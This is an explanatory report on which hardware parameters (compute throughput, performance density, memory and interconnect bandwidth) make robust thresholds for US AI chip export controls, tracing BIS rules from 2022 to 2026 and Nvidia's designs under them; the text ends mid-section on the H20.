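# What makes a hardware parameter a robust basis for AI chip export controls

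## What an export threshold for AI chips measures

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government's permission before shipping certain processors to certain countries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers these controls. It issued its first general rule on AI chips for China in October 2022. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images but which also suit the matrix multiplications at the core of an AI model. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the GPUs that most AI developers use.

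The US government worries about China's armed forces and security services using AI. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Thea Kendler (2022), then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, listed faster military decision making, electronic warfare and facial-recognition surveillance among the concerns. Nobody can tell from a chip whether it will be used for these purposes, so the rules rely on numbers an exporter can determine, such as how fast the chip multiplies or passes data to its neighbours. People disagree about which number is the best basis for a rule, and much of the disagreement goes back to a limit that BIS introduced in 2022 and dropped a year later.

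### From a number to a licence

Each entry on the US Commerce Control List describes a kind of product in technical terms and sets out the destinations for which it needs a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October rule, added an entry for advanced AI chips under export control classification number (ECCN) 3A090. If a chip's specifications match the entry, the exporter needs a licence to send it to China. BIS announced that it would review most applications under a presumption of denial, so in practice the entry's technical threshold determined which chips Chinese buyers could get.

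A chip that falls short of the description usually doesn't need an export licence. In 2022 such a chip fell under a lower entry, 3A991.p, which required a licence for Iran, Syria and North Korea but not for an ordinary sale to China. But BIS also controls exports by buyer, through a list of named organisations, and by use, so a chip under the lower entry could still need a licence if it was going into a Chinese supercomputer.

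The control parameter is the measurable property in the entry, and the threshold is the value at which the rule begins to apply. Both are stand-ins for a capability. Asked which parameters of AI BIS had considered, Kendler replied that the controls are based on the chip's technical parameters and are not tied to a definition of artificial intelligence. A poor stand-in can let through chips that would do the work BIS wants to prevent, or it can stop sales of chips, such as gaming cards, that BIS does not want to stop.

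### Four numbers on one chip

Four properties of AI chips have served as control parameters or as components of one. The A100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2020, is a useful example because the 2022 thresholds almost exactly matched its specifications.

*Compute throughput* is the peak number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second. A chip reaches this peak only when every arithmetic unit is busy at once, which seldom happens in real programs. *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025) lists the A100's peak as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. US rules now express compute throughput as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation, so the A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

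*Performance density* is TPP divided by the area of the processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Cutting a design in half halves its TPP but doesn't change its performance density. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the measure as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations per second into each square millimetre.

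*Memory bandwidth* is the rate at which the processor exchanges data with its attached memory. The A100, like most leading AI chips, uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Its memory bandwidth is about 2,039 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this rate matters most to programs that need a lot of data in memory and often move it to and from the processor. Language models are programs of this kind.

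*Interconnect bandwidth* is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The A100 does this mainly over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs, at 600 GB/s, less than a third of the speed at which it accesses its own memory. A chip working alone has little use for this link, but a few thousand chips working on one model depend on it.

How much each number matters depends on what the chip is used for. *Training* builds a model by processing enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Large models need many chips for this, and the chips must keep exchanging partial results. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, and for a language model it has two phases. In *prefill*, the chip processes the user's whole prompt, many words at a time. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token (a word or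 a piece of one) at a time, and it has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token.

Prefill and decode differ enough that some operators run them on separate machines. The Chinese developer DeepSeek runs prefill on units of 32 Nvidia H800 chips and decode on units of 144, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

Engineers describe the difference with the term *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. Prefill applies each weight it fetches to many tokens, so its arithmetic intensity is high and the chip's compute throughput tends to limit its speed. Decode does little arithmetic on each byte, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. A cap on compute throughput therefore slows prefill more than decode, and a cap on memory bandwidth does the reverse. A designer who must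 reduce one of the four numbers will look for the one that the customer's work needs least.

### The interconnect limit of 2022

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. Its total transfer rate, counting both directions over all inputs and outputs except those to its working memory, had to be at least 600 GB/s. Its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, also had to be at least 4,800. BIS noted in the rule that 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits would meet this second condition. The A100 narrowly met both, with 600 GB/s and 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits.

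The rule included a condition on link speed because chips with fast links are the ones suited to being networked in data centres and supercomputers, as Fortune (2023) explained. Kendler presented the two conditions as part of a deliberately narrow rule that would affect only the most advanced chips and not ordinary trade.

Nvidia responded with chips that met only one of the two conditions for control. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, eeNews Europe reported, but its compute throughput stayed at 312 trillion operations per second, according to the Lenovo Press product guide. A spokesperson told Reuters that the chip had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022, so the substitute was ready at about the same time as the rule. The spokesperson also said that the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed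 to exceed the limit. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software lock on the link would not have been enough.

In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer flagship, the H100. The South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users of the new version. The H800's links ran at 400 GB/s, down from 900 on the H100, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), in which DeepSeek's engineers described the hardware they had trained on. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 300 GB/s. The engineers' figure is the better one to use, but both are well under the limit. The H800 also lost some performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs but AI training mostly does not.

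BIS closed the gap in October 2023, a year after opening it. BIS (2023) explained in the new rule that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" from open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community. That passage does not name the chips, but CSET links it to those Nvidia had designed around the interconnect limit. BIS announced in the accompanying press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), that it was removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter, citing public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. A compute score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under the control. The control therefore covered the A800 and H800, whose compute had not been reduced.

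### What the word "and" did

Suppose a rule applies only to chips that exceed both limit A and limit B. A designer can avoid the rule by getting under either limit, and will reduce whichever parameter matters less to the buyer. The pair is therefore only as effective as the weaker limit, however well the other is set.

Nvidia could avoid the 2022 rule by bringing a chip below either the compute limit or the link-speed limit. The H100 shows most clearly why reducing link speed was the easier option. It performs roughly three times the arithmetic of an A100, so getting below the compute limit would have meant giving up about two thirds of its computing performance. Nvidia instead gave up a little over half of the interconnect bandwidth, and a smaller cut would have been enough. For the A100, the compute limit was also easy to avoid, since a cut of about 4 per cent would have taken the chip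 below 4,800.

If BIS had joined the limits with "or", the A800 would have needed a licence from the start. The 2022 rule did use "or" for its lower entry, 3A991.p, which covered any chip with either 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s. But "or" also brings in many chips that are strong on one measure and harmless for the control's purpose. When BIS dropped the link condition in 2023, the control also covered some high-end gaming cards, such as CSET's example of the Nvidia RTX 4090, which then needed an expedited form of permission for export to China.

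Joining two limits with "and" has the opposite effect when they define which chips get lenient treatment. In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 GB/s. A chip must be under both limits to qualify, so a designer can't make it eligible by cutting links, or by reducing only whichever of the two quantities is easier to sacrifice, unless the other is already low enough.

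### Four tests

The interconnect limit failed in some respects but not others, and distinguishing them matters because a replacement could easily fix one fault and introduce another.

An export threshold should be measurable, meaning that an exporter and a regulator who examine the same chip get the same number, and that the number is hard to manipulate. The interconnect limit mostly met this standard, since nobody seems to have disputed that the A800 was under it. But the 2022 rule relied on the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and CSIS objects that a manufacturer could understate the link speed or sell a chip whose speed the buyer can change later. The "programmable" wording nominally covers adjustable links but not understated figures. One commenter also asked BIS to explain how to add up the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. BIS replied that it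 was retaining the parameter, although the same document deleted it.

**Predictive value.** A control parameter should track how well a chip trains and runs AI models, at least near the threshold, so chips that differ widely on the parameter should also differ widely in usefulness. The interconnect limit appeared to fail this test, since the H800 had less than half the link speed of the H100 and BIS still considered chips of this kind nearly comparable for training. That judgement doesn't settle what a much deeper cut would do. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls the reduction significant and describes how DeepSeek arranged its training to compensate, so link speed did matter to the chip's users, though not enough to stop them from training on it.

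A good parameter resists workarounds, which are lawful changes to a chip's design or use that keep performance while staying below the threshold. Anyone who uses one should lose roughly as much capability as regulators intended. The interconnect limit failed this test more plainly than any other parameter, partly because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both that limit and a performance limit. An interconnect limit on its own would have had a different record.

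**Stability as chips and models change.** A threshold should keep the same meaning for some years as chips improve and developers change how they build and run models. The interconnect bandwidth limit lasted one year, which is too short to show whether it could have done so. When BIS dropped the limit, it cited recent technological developments but did not specify them in the press release. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) criticizes the limit for taking too little account of the types of models that developers could train on chips below it, which suggests a fault in the original design as much as any effect of later changes in technology.

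### Three positions on what to limit

People who accept that the interconnect limit failed disagree about what should replace it. One position is to limit arithmetic performance, as BIS did in 2023 when it kept the compute threshold and added a limit on performance density to catch smaller chips that buyers could combine in large numbers. On this view, the mistake in 2022 was making the compute limit depend on anything else.

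The opposing position is to limit how fast chips can move data. CSIS argues that earlier controls underrated memory bandwidth, because processors are now so fast that they are often idle until data arrives, and that controlling high-bandwidth memory could be more effective than controlling GPUs alone. The January 2026 threshold for memory bandwidth fits this view. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* gives a reason for the threshold, which is that faster memory makes it possible to train larger models and use each chip more efficiently. Interconnect bandwidth could also be controlled again, either with a lower threshold or without requiring that a chip also exceed a performance threshold.

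A third camp doubts that any threshold based on a single chip's specifications will stay effective for long. It would look beyond the chip to the quantity a buyer accumulates, the data centres that house the chips, or who uses the computing power. *Whack-a-Chip* makes the sceptical part of this case, arguing that hardware thresholds are futile. BIS has moved in this direction while keeping its chip thresholds. A rule in force since 19 November 2026, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is.

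## The case for limiting compute throughput and performance density

When BIS dropped the interconnect limit in October 2023, it kept the compute limit and built the new rule around it. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told reporters that the changes were "specifically designed to control access to computing power", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes*. The law firm A&O Shearman reported in *U.S. Clarifies and Strengthens Restrictions on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023) that BIS removed the interconnect limit because interconnect bandwidth is not the best gauge of a chip's capacity for AI.

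### Why arithmetic

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. The total number of operations depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, and hardly at all on the chip, so researchers use it to compare training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) charts notable models by the number of operations used to train them, alongside the thresholds in Executive Order 14110. The order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden issued it in the same month as the chip rule, and President Trump later revoked it.

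Four quantities determine the total:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of running × share of the peak achieved

Performing 10²⁶ operations in a year would take about 10,200 Nvidia A100s running constantly at their peak, or about 3,200 H200s, a chip from 2024. A buyer limited to chips that perform 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the lowest of the 2023 thresholds, would need about 31,700. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak and so need more chips, but the ratios change little if each chip achieves a similar share. The buyer of the slowest chips needs about ten times as many as the buyer of H200s, and also has to pay for the electricity, buildings and cabling to run them. A compute limit works by raising these costs, which a rich enough buyer can still pay.

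The other half of the argument is that a designer can't remove arithmetic units from an AI chip without making it worse at running AI workloads. When the links between chips are slow, programmers can rearrange the work so that the chips exchange less data, as DeepSeek's engineers did with the H800. They have no comparable remedy for missing arithmetic units. They can look for algorithms that need fewer operations, but those algorithms also help competitors with faster chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, however, lists progress in algorithms and hardware as a reason to revise compute thresholds over time.

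A compute limit is also simpler. In *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse*, an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, analyst Bill Drexel compares it favourably with looking for a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth". The drawback, according to the article, is that a rule based on computing power alone would have to cover less powerful chips, possibly including the graphics cards in gaming computers.

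### How the rule counts arithmetic

The 2022 rule multiplied operations per second by bit length without defining an operation, and a commenter told BIS that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed, and in 2023 it replaced the old calculation with a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), a step that matrix multiplication repeats. Manufacturers count it as two operations on their datasheets, which is why the TPP formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the length of the longest number being multiplied. If the chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

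The A100 can perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. For the H200, Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. The H200's TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, a little more than three times the A100's.

Chips usually multiply short numbers faster than long ones, so the formula multiplies speed by bit length to keep a chip from scoring twice as high merely because it is working with numbers half as long. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip reaches different TPPs at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. The formula ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip some of the zeros. Exporters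 still have some room to dispute which figure to enter.

The second formula sets the arithmetic against the silicon that performs it:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area, in square millimetres, is the area of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. CSET explains that in practice this means dies made with processes of about 16 nanometres or finer. The figure covers the whole of each such die, including its built-in caches, but not the separate memory stacks beside it.

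*All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023) gives the A100's die area as 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. It gives the H100's performance density as 19.45. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H200 has the same density as the H100 because it contains the same logic die.

### The two tiers of October 2023

BIS used the two numbers to define two groups of chips within ECCN 3A090. A chip belongs to a group if it meets either of that group's two tests.

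| Branch | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

A data-centre chip under 3A090.a needed an ordinary licence, and BIS presumed that it would refuse one for China. BIS created a licence exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, for data-centre chips that fell only under 3A090.b. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping these chips to China, and the government then had 25 days to object. BIS said in the rule that it covered this weaker group because "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use such chips to train large AI systems.

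Goujon and Kleinhans calculated both numbers for several chips on the market in 2023. The last column of the table applies the rule's thresholds to their figures.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 3A090.a, both branches |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 3A090.a, both branches |
| AMD MI250 | 5,792 | 3.76 | 3A090.a, on TPP alone |
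| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | 3A090.a, second branch only |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | 3A090.b |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | neither |
| Google TPU v3 | 1,968 | 3.04 | neither |

The density threshold of 5.92 is just below the A100's 6.04. BIS had also set the compute threshold just below the A100 a year earlier, so the A100 remained the benchmark for deciding which chips to keep from China.

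BIS was more lenient with chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Such a chip stayed outside 3A090 if its TPP was below 4,800, and otherwise qualified for the notification procedure. BIS explained that it didn't want the expanded thresholds to catch more and more of these chips over time. The exemption largely solves the problem of catching gaming chips, but it depends on a judgement about the product as well as a measurement. CSET expected officials to look at the maker's advertising and at features such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections. BIS had dropped link speed as a threshold, but it could still help officials decide whether a chip was meant for data centres.

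### "Or" in place of "and"

Under 3A090.a, a chip needs a licence if it satisfies either branch. Falling short on one could exempt it from the licence requirement in 2022, but no longer does. Export Compliance Daily reported that an official described this to reporters as a "bright line restriction".

Officials also told reporters that the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. It does, but both chips have a TPP above 4,800, so they would be controlled without it. The density threshold makes a difference for chips such as Google's TPU v4, whose TPP is below 4,800.

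The second branch still requires both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so a designer can avoid it by lowering either number. The same weakness undid the 2022 rule, but BIS had a reason to accept it here. CSET points out that a TPP threshold of 1,600 alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards that the government did not want to control. Nvidia's V100, which dates from 2017, exceeds 1,600 but is not controlled because its density is only 2.45. A density threshold alone would have caught modern chips too small to matter for training.

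The second tier makes it harder to exploit the remaining requirement that a chip meet both a TPP and a density threshold. If a designer lowers the density of a chip with a TPP of 3,000 from 6 to 5, the chip moves from 3A090.a to 3A090.b. At that TPP, a chip avoids both groups only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,875 square millimetres of silicon, over twice the area of the A100's die.

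### Many small chips in place of one large one

Buyers can get the same amount of computation from many weak chips as from a few powerful ones, so a limit on TPP alone leaves a gap. BIS said it added performance density to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would equal the restricted ones.

Suppose a company designs a chip with a TPP of 8,000 on a die of 800 square millimetres. If the only limit is a TPP of 4,800, the chip needs a licence. The company could split the design into four separate chips, each with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 200 square millimetres. None of the four would need a licence, and a customer could order 4,000 of them instead of 1,000 large chips and get the same total TPP.

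Under the 2023 rule, the small chips need the same licence as the original. Splitting the chip divides both TPP and area by four, so density stays at 10 (8,000 ÷ 800 for the large chip and 2,000 ÷ 200 for each small one). With a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 10, each small chip exceeds the rule's thresholds of 1,600 and 5.92.

To sell the small chips freely at the same TPP, the company would have to bring their density below 3.2 by giving each one more than 625 square millimetres of die. Four of them would then use over 2,500 square millimetres of silicon to do the work that 800 did before. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, thought this limit so restrictive that Nvidia would basically have to go back to the V100. Nvidia instead made the H20, a chip for China that kept a large die and switched part of it off.

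The same reasoning applies to manufacturing. Chips are cut from silicon wafers of a fixed size, and A&O Shearman's account of the rule links a chip's performance density to the computing capability of the whole wafer. Apart from losses at the edges and from defects, a wafer's total TPP is the density multiplied by the usable area, however the manufacturer divides it into chips. Goujon and Kleinhans calculate that 66 A100 dies fit on one wafer, for a total of about 329,000 TPP. At a density just under 3.2, the same silicon would yield a little over half of that. The limit therefore reduces the computing capability a buyer can get from each wafer, though it doesn't restrict how many wafers they can buy.

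Manufacturers have their own reasons to prefer small dies. Goujon and Kleinhans illustrate this with a wafer that has 20 random defects. If the wafer holds 66 A100 dies, the defects could leave 46 good ones, or 70 per cent. If it holds 600 of Apple's much smaller A13 phone processors, 580 are good, or 97 per cent. A limit on TPP alone would have given designers another reason to use small dies, which already saved them money.

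An official told reporters that the density limit was aimed at "chiplet workarounds". Chiplets are small dies that a manufacturer combines in a single package. The density limit wasn't strictly necessary for them because, as CSET notes, exporters have had to add up the processing performance of everything on one circuit board since the 2022 rule. If the company in the example put its four small chips on one board, their total of 8,000 would already exceed the TPP threshold. The density limit matters for chips that the buyer receives on separate boards and connects afterwards.

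The density test also stops applying below a TPP of 1,600. If the same design is split into eight chips, each has a TPP of 1,000 and falls outside 3A090. The buyer then has to connect eight chips, and data moves more slowly between chips than within them, so this workaround is unattractive but still possible. At a November 2023 briefing, reproduced in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, Kendler conceded that the controls limited individual chips but buyers could reach the same capabilities by networking many of them. She asked industry for technical ways to cap the number of chips in a network. Three years later, BIS began adding up TPP across whole data centres, as Morrison Foerster reports.

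The density limit also covers products that few people had asked BIS to restrict. Patel and colleagues were surprised that it covered Nvidia's L4, which they thought was well below the level at which even China hawks wanted controls. The L4 is small but efficient, and the density threshold is designed to catch efficient chips.

### Arithmetic units that wait for data

Critics of the compute limit object that a program's speed often depends on how quickly the chip can deliver data to its arithmetic units, which neither TPP nor performance density measures. The H100 and H200 score identically on both metrics, but the H200 has six stacks of newer high-bandwidth memory, while the H100 has five of an older kind. The Institute for Progress attributes the H200's better inference performance to this difference.

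A simple formula captures both the objection and the usual reply to it:

operations per second ≤ the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The A100's compute and memory limits are equal at about 153 operations per byte, which is its peak throughput of 312 trillion operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth of 2,039 GB/s. Decode for a single user performs only about one operation per byte, because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the A100 to roughly 2 trillion operations per second, less than 1 per cent of its peak, and halving the chip's TPP would not slow decode for this user. Operators get more out of the chip by serving many users at once, because each weight they fetch is then used in more operations. With a large enough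 group, the compute limit begins to matter again.

Defenders of the compute limit reply that a chip can't exceed its peak arithmetic rate, however good its memory and links. A chip with a low TPP will therefore train models slowly, though one with a high TPP may be slow too. A regulator who relies on TPP will sometimes stop a chip that is less useful than its TPP suggests. Patel and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's L40S, which in their scathing account sold to buyers who read the headline arithmetic figure and expected the performance of an A100. For an agency trying to deny China the means to train large models, stopping such a chip is a more tolerable mistake than letting a useful one through.

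The reply is convincing for work that keeps the arithmetic units busy, but much less so for decode. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for chip designs that comply with the US limits and run language models as fast as possible. Their optimised, compliant designs were only 4 per cent faster than a restricted chip in prefill but 27 per cent faster in decode. The small gain in prefill is what one would expect if the compute limit acts as a ceiling. They also tested how well different measures predict performance, and found that adding architectural constraints to the existing measures made the spread of results among chips up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical compute alone.

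In 2023 BIS could treat decode as secondary because its stated concern was chips for training advanced models. But BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened case-by-case review to chips such as the H200, now limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

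## The case for limiting memory and interconnect bandwidth

People who would rather limit bandwidth argue that chips' arithmetic performance has grown much faster than their ability to move data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory doubled only every 3.29 to 3.41 years. At those rates, arithmetic performance grows almost 130-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth about eightfold. On this view, a compute limit restricts the wrong resource, because a designer with arithmetic to spare can give some of it up without making the chip much less useful to the buyer.

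CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* argues that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and that no company that has spent billions on a data centre can tolerate processors that sit idle most of the time waiting for data from memory.

The arguments for limiting memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth differ because memory bandwidth matters even to someone with a single chip, while interconnect bandwidth matters mainly to people who run many chips together.

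### Why developers split a model across chips

Large language models don't fit on one chip. A model with 70 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 GB, and the larger version of the A100 holds 80 GB. Training needs far more memory, because for each weight the chips also store a gradient (the direction in which the weight should change), running averages of earlier gradients and a more precise copy of the weight itself. With the usual training method this comes to about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 GB, enough to fill 14 A100s before they process any text. The largest training runs also need many chips to finish in a reasonable time, since one chip would take thousands of years.

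Developers have four main ways of dividing the work, and they usually combine several.

In *data parallelism*, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. Each copy computes its own gradients, and the copies then exchange and average them so that all make the same change to their weights. The exchange moves a lot of data, but it happens only once per training step, and much of it can run while the chips are still computing.

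*Tensor parallelism* splits individual weight matrices across chips. Each chip multiplies the same input by its own slice and gets part of the answer. The chips have to combine their parts before any of them can continue, which happens several times in every layer. Developers therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism within a group of about eight chips that share the fastest links. DeepSeek's engineers avoided it altogether when they trained on H800s.

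With *pipeline parallelism*, each chip holds a few consecutive layers of the model. It sends only the output of its last layer to the next chip, and during training it also receives gradients back from that chip. This works tolerably well over slow links. The main drawback is that later chips sit idle until the first results reach them.

*Expert parallelism* is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative sub-networks (the experts) and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The experts are on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and the results have to come back. Any chip may need to send data to any other, in a pattern that isn't known in advance because it depends on the text.

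The table gives rough sizes for a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. The model represents each token as 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each and processes 8,192 tokens in a batch. The last row is for a mixture-of-experts layer of the same width that sends each token to eight experts.

| Parallelism | What crosses the links | Size of one exchange | How often in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for all the weights | 140 GB | Once per step, which may cover many batches |
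| Tensor | Partial results for every token | 134 MB | Four times per layer for each batch |
| Pipeline | Output of one group of layers | 134 MB | Twice per batch between neighbouring chips |
| Expert | Each token's data, to eight experts | Up to 1.07 GB | Four times per layer for each batch |

Each tensor exchange is fairly small, but 80 layers require 320 of them, which together move about 43 GB for every 8,192 tokens. The chips mostly have to wait for each exchange to finish.

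### What a link limit would spare

A limit on interconnect bandwidth is attractive because a model that fits on one chip generates no traffic between chips. The limit should therefore slow a large training cluster without affecting a person who plays games, edits video or runs a small model on one card. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, has no NVLink connection and exchanges data through an ordinary expansion slot at about 64 GB/s, counting both directions, far below the 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s.

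Limiting interconnect bandwidth also reduces the economies of scale in AI, because when links are slow, each added chip brings less benefit than the last. The Institute for Progress observes that American companies rarely build many small clusters when they could build bigger ones, because large clusters of well-connected chips are more efficient.

The threshold is hard to set. A developer with slow links can use less tensor parallelism and more pipeline and data parallelism, and DeepSeek had enough bandwidth to do this at 400 GB/s. Supporters of a new link limit can fairly reply that the 2022 threshold was too high, and that BIS has never tried a much lower one for sales to China. But a lower threshold would also affect inference, because the largest models need many chips for that too. DeepSeek's decode units, for example, have 144 chips each. A link limit therefore separates large models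 from small ones better than it separates training from inference.

### Why decode keeps going back to memory

Decode fetches the weights again for every token because they don't fit on the processor. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to run through the whole model before it can start on the next token. The A100's largest on-chip cache holds 40 MB, while the example model's weights take up 140 GB, so the chip has overwritten the first layer's weights long before it reaches the last layer. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, says decode tends to be "memory bandwidth bound".

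During decode, a chip that serves many users at once can share each read of the model's weights among them, but each additional user adds a separate key-value cache to read. This cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again, and the chip normally reads all of them back for each new token. In an 80-layer model of a common design, the cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token, or roughly 10 GB for a conversation of 30,000 tokens.

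Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) made long outputs common because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. For each extra token, the chip reads the model's weights again, along with a cache that grows with every token, so doubling the length of an output more than doubles the data the chip has to fetch.

Developers also came to need inference to build models. The Institute for Progress points out that they use it to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the successful ones. The institute also cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that inference grew from 10 per cent of the use of Nvidia's chips to 40 per cent over the six or seven years to February 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.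 BIS had designed its 2023 thresholds around training, but by 2025 a chip that was good only at inference could do much of the work of developing a frontier model.

### The 2024 limit on high-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first used memory bandwidth as a control parameter in December 2024, but applied it only to memory sold by itself. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added certain high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to ECCN 3A090 as a new paragraph, 3A090.c. The rule targeted Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and import the memory, above all Huawei.

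HBM is a promising target for export controls because few companies make it. According to CSIS, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world market, and one analyst estimates that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. The rule applies to the Korean companies because they use American equipment to make their chips.

The threshold is a density:

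memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package in GB/s ÷ its area in mm²

HBM needs a licence for China if its bandwidth in GB/s, divided by its area in square millimetres, is greater than 2. For example, a stack that delivers 400 GB/s from 100 square millimetres scores 4. BIS gave the same reason for this measure as for performance density, that chip designers could get around a limit on total bandwidth by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold, while ordinary memory chips did not.

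BIS also created a licence exception for HBM with a density below 3.3. The supplier must sell directly to the company that designs the finished chip and ship directly to the site that packages it. If that site does not belong to a company from the United States or certain partner countries, it must send the finished chips back to the supplier, who counts the memory stacks in them. A discrepancy of more than 1 per cent is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping more. The country-wide control begins above a density of 2, although CSIS gives the threshold as 3.3, which is the ceiling for the exception. Officials told CSIS they meant to let China keep buying HBM2, which dates from 2016, subject to strict checks.

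The control came late enough for Huawei to stockpile a year's worth of HBM, according to the Institute for Progress, which reports that news of the plan leaked nearly six months beforehand. The rule also deliberately exempts HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, as long as processing is the main function of the combined product. BIS reasoned that the existing controls on the finished product were sufficient, which for AI chips meant the controls on TPP and performance density. A Chinese company that couldn't freely buy HBM on its own could therefore still get several stacks of it by buying an Nvidia H20.

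### The argument over the H20

Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance to fit the 2023 thresholds but kept its memory bandwidth high, at about 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 GB/s for the restricted H100.

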